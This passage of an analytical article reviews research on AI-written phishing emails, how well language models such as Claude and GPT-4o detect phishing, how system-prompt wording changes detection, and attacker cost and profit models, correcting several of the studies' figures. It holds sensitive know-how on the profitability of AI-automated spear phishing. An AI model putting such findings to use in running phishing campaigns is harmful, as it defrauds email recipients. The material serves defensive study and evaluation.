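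Claude's advice may have been more useful than its ratings. It often recommended not replying, or checking the company's official website to see whether the offer existed. That is good advice even if the model has misjudged the email. GPT-4 rarely gave useful recommendations, and the other two models never did.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes detected phishing better than people but were often slightly less accurate. They counted every person who didn't click as having detected the phishing. This overstates human detection, since some people probably never saw the email and others may not have wanted a Starbucks card. For the hybrid email, this method gives a human detection rate of 57% among all recipients but 19% among active participants. The participants were going through their inboxes as usual, while the chatbots had instructions to examine each email.

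### The 381-email test

For their 2026 paper, Heiding and colleagues ran a larger test on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o processed the sender's address, subject and text, then rated each email's suspiciousness from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counted as phishing.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
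| AI-written, from the 2024 trial | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented recipients | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Expert-written | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails. The ones it missed, about ten, were all ordinary phishing, which the researchers had expected to be easy to detect. Some of these emails came from a 2007 collection that may have been in the models' training data, which would have made them easier for Claude to flag.

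Claude's 97.25% detection rate mostly reflects one style of email. AI models wrote 301 of the 363 phishing emails using the same prompt template. Claude often gave the sender's details as its reason for suspicion, so it may have picked up on something these emails had in common.

GPT-4o's poor result is a reason not to assume that all language models perform alike as detectors. Its average score was 24 for the phishing emails that Claude had written for invented recipients and 22 for legitimate emails, so a lower threshold would have done little to separate them.

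Claude produced no false positives, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 15% (one-sided 95% limit). This uncertainty matters because phishing makes up only roughly 1% of email, according to an estimate Heiding and colleagues cite. Out of 10,000 emails, Claude would catch about 97 of the 100 phishing emails. It would also block 99 legitimate emails if its false-positive rate were 1%, and nearly 1,500 if the rate were 15%.

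The researchers write that priming did not increase false positives. That fits Claude's results, but they report that in a smaller test of five models, Mistral's model produced many false positives when primed.

### Existing filters and the effect of instructions

Conventional filters have caught few AI-written phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues report that TU Braunschweig's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. The emails in their trial did not go through the filter, so this was presumably a separate check, and they give few details of it. In the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, filters blocked none of the AI-written emails, although they had blocked some ordinary phishing emails in a pilot.

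Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found a similar but less extreme pattern. Nine of the ten existing detectors they tested did worse on AI-written material than on human-written material. The detector that did best on human-written material scored 0.78 on it and 0.53 on AI-written material, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The two sets came from different collections, so AI authorship may not be the only reason for the drop.

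These results don't show that Claude would beat a commercial filter in practice. Nobody ran both on the same emails, and a usable filter also has to let legitimate email through.

A language model's instructions can change this balance drastically. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, gave 11 models 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, all synthetic. Each model decided whether to follow the links in an email or block them. Litvak varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before it sees any email. GPT-4o-mini missed under 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, but 97% when they stressed efficiency.

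Caution had a price. Averaged across the 11 models, the security-first instructions missed only 7% of phishing but blocked 57% of legitimate emails.

These results, from a much larger sample, support the idea that a primed question helps models catch phishing. Under neutral standing instructions, a security-minded question raised the share of phishing caught from 53% to 67% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 45% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

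Claude's perfect score on 18 legitimate emails may not hold up on other emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model in the same family, blocked 70% of Litvak's legitimate emails on average across six sets of instructions. The rate could be very different in a real inbox, since an AI model wrote these emails too. More specific instructions helped. With one set, Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 96.7% of phishing emails and 5.0% of legitimate ones. If 1% of email is phishing, though, it would still block about five legitimate emails for every phishing email it caught.

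### The 2024 cost formula

To estimate costs, Heiding and colleagues calculated how much an attacker must earn from each successful email to cover the time spent:

revenue needed per success = cost of the attacker's time ÷ (success rate × number of targets)

Heiding and colleagues assumed that ordinary phishing takes 15 minutes of work at $34.55 an hour, the average US wage in January 2024, which comes to $8.64. With 112 targets and a 19% success rate, about 21 people click, so each click must bring in $0.41 to cover the cost.

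In their summary table, Heiding and colleagues call this figure the cost per attack attempt and define an attempt as one email. That label is wrong, because an email in this example costs $8.64 ÷ 112, or about $0.08. The last column below gives the recalculated cost per email for each method.

| Method | Time for 112 targets | Assumed success rate | Revenue needed per success | Cost per email (reworked) |
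|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert spear phishing | 590 min | 66% | $4.60 | $3.03 |
| Hybrid spear phishing | 127 min | 43% | $1.52 | $0.65 |
| Ordinary phishing | 15 min | 19% | $0.41 | $0.08 |
| Automated spear phishing (projected) | 15 min | 66% | $0.12 | $0.08 |
| AI phishing | 5 min | 30% | $0.09 | $0.03 |

The $0.12 figure for fully automated spear phishing was a projection. The researchers had not yet built a system that gathered information about its targets, and they assumed that its emails would do as well as the expert's. Their 2024 trial partly supported this assumption, with a 54% click rate. With the 10% click rate from Braunschweig, the same formula gives $0.77.

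The saving from adding AI in the hybrid emails depends on a time estimate that is hard to justify. The researchers say they based both the 590 and the 127 minutes on how long participants took to fill in the sign-up survey, as a stand-in for the attacker's research. But participants typically took four or five minutes, so 112 surveys would take at least 450 minutes. The researchers don't explain in the article how the hybrid method took only 127. At 450 minutes, an attacker would need to earn $5.38 per success with the hybrid email, more than with the expert email, because the hybrid email's assumed success rate was lower.

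Heiding and colleagues also give a general model that doesn't depend on these numbers. A profit-maximising attacker targets a person whenever the chance of success multiplied by the expected revenue exceeds the cost of trying. If the cost falls or the chance of success rises, everyone who was worth targeting still is, and others may become so. The expected number of victims therefore stays the same or increases. This is a sound argument that cheaper personalisation encourages more of it, as long as defences stay the same.

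### The 2026 profit model

In the 2026 paper, Heiding and colleagues estimated hourly profit instead. They added the conversion rate, which is the share of clicks that lead to a payoff:

profit per hour = (click rate × conversion rate × payoff − fixed costs) ÷ hours per email − hourly wage

The wage is what the attacker could have earned in another job. For the fully automated emails, the researchers used a 53.8% click rate, a $136 payoff, fixed costs of $0.05 and one minute of work per email. Because they lacked phishing data, they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, with a median of 2.35%.

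An email then brings in about $1.72 on average, or $1.67 after fixed costs. At sixty emails an hour, that comes to about $100 an hour, or about $66 after subtracting the US wage.

The result is very sensitive to the click rate. Recalculating with the 10% from Braunschweig instead of 53.8%, and everything else unchanged, gives about $0.32 per email. The attacker would lose about $18 an hour at US wages. At the global average wage of $2.25, which the researchers also used, the attacker would gain about $14 an hour.

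Automated phishing could still be profitable in a rich country despite the $18 loss, which comes from charging a full minute of human labour for each email. Even with a 10% click rate, an attacker who spent less than about 28 seconds per email would make a profit at US wages, and a fully automated system might need even less time.

The treatment of time is a bigger problem for the methods without AI. The 2026 model counts 15 minutes for every ordinary phishing email, although an attacker can write one text and send it to everyone. In the 2024 article, the researchers assumed that 15 minutes covered all 112 targets. With that assumption, the 2026 model's result at US wages changes from a loss of $33 an hour to a profit of about $126, nearly twice the figure for the AI emails.

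The expert emails have a similar mismatch. The model assumes each one takes 30 minutes, close to the 34 minutes the researchers needed to research a target and write a tailored email by hand. But the 54% click rate came from a single text they sent to the whole expert group. The model is reasonable evidence that AI is more profitable than tailoring every email by hand, but it doesn't show that AI is more profitable than mass phishing.

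Two other simplifications probably make every kind of phishing look more profitable than it is. The researchers leave out the time needed to turn a click into money, and they don't account for people adapting, though they acknowledge that large profits may not last once that happens.

### "Up to 50 times"

Heiding and colleagues state in their abstract that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns, but they don't show how they got this number. The closest figures they give are hourly profits at the global average wage. With the median conversion rate, AI earns $98.0 an hour and the expert $1.2, a ratio of about 82. With the highest rate, 7.9%, they earn $341.9 and $9.4, a ratio of about 36. In every other case listed, the expert loses money, so a ratio would be meaningless.

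An hourly ratio is also of little use for a campaign with a fixed list of targets, because AI handles far more emails in an hour. Recalculated per email, the profit is $1.63 for AI and $0.60 for the expert at the median conversion rate, and $5.70 and $4.68 at the highest. AI therefore makes 1.2 to 2.7 times as much from the same list, before the cost of building the system.

The researchers put that cost at $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time. They say AI becomes more profitable than expert phishing at around 5,000 targets, whatever the conversion rate. But they also find that, at the median rate, AI doesn't break even until 9,878 targets. The expert makes a small profit from the start, so AI would still be behind at 5,000. AI saves 29 minutes per email, which is worth only about $1.09 at a wage of $2.25 an hour, so it would overtake the expert at roughly 15,500 targets. At US wages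 the saving is far larger, and about 1,000 targets would be enough.

### What screening would cost

Heiding and colleagues used the same model to assess whether language models are worth paying for as a defence. They estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs between $3 and $9. They calculate that, at the lowest conversion rate (0.6%), GPT-5 would pay for itself if at least 0.69% of emails were phishing, and Claude Opus if at least 1.12% were. They conclude that screening may already be worthwhile in some circumstances.

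Those thresholds seem to assume that people click on every phishing email that reaches them. With the trial's 54% click rate, the thresholds rise to about 1.3% and 2.1%, both above the estimated 1% of email that is phishing. With the highest conversion rate, screening would still easily pay for itself. But the calculation leaves out the cost of blocking legitimate emails by mistake, which could easily exceed the price of running the model for an organisation that receives mostly legitimate email.
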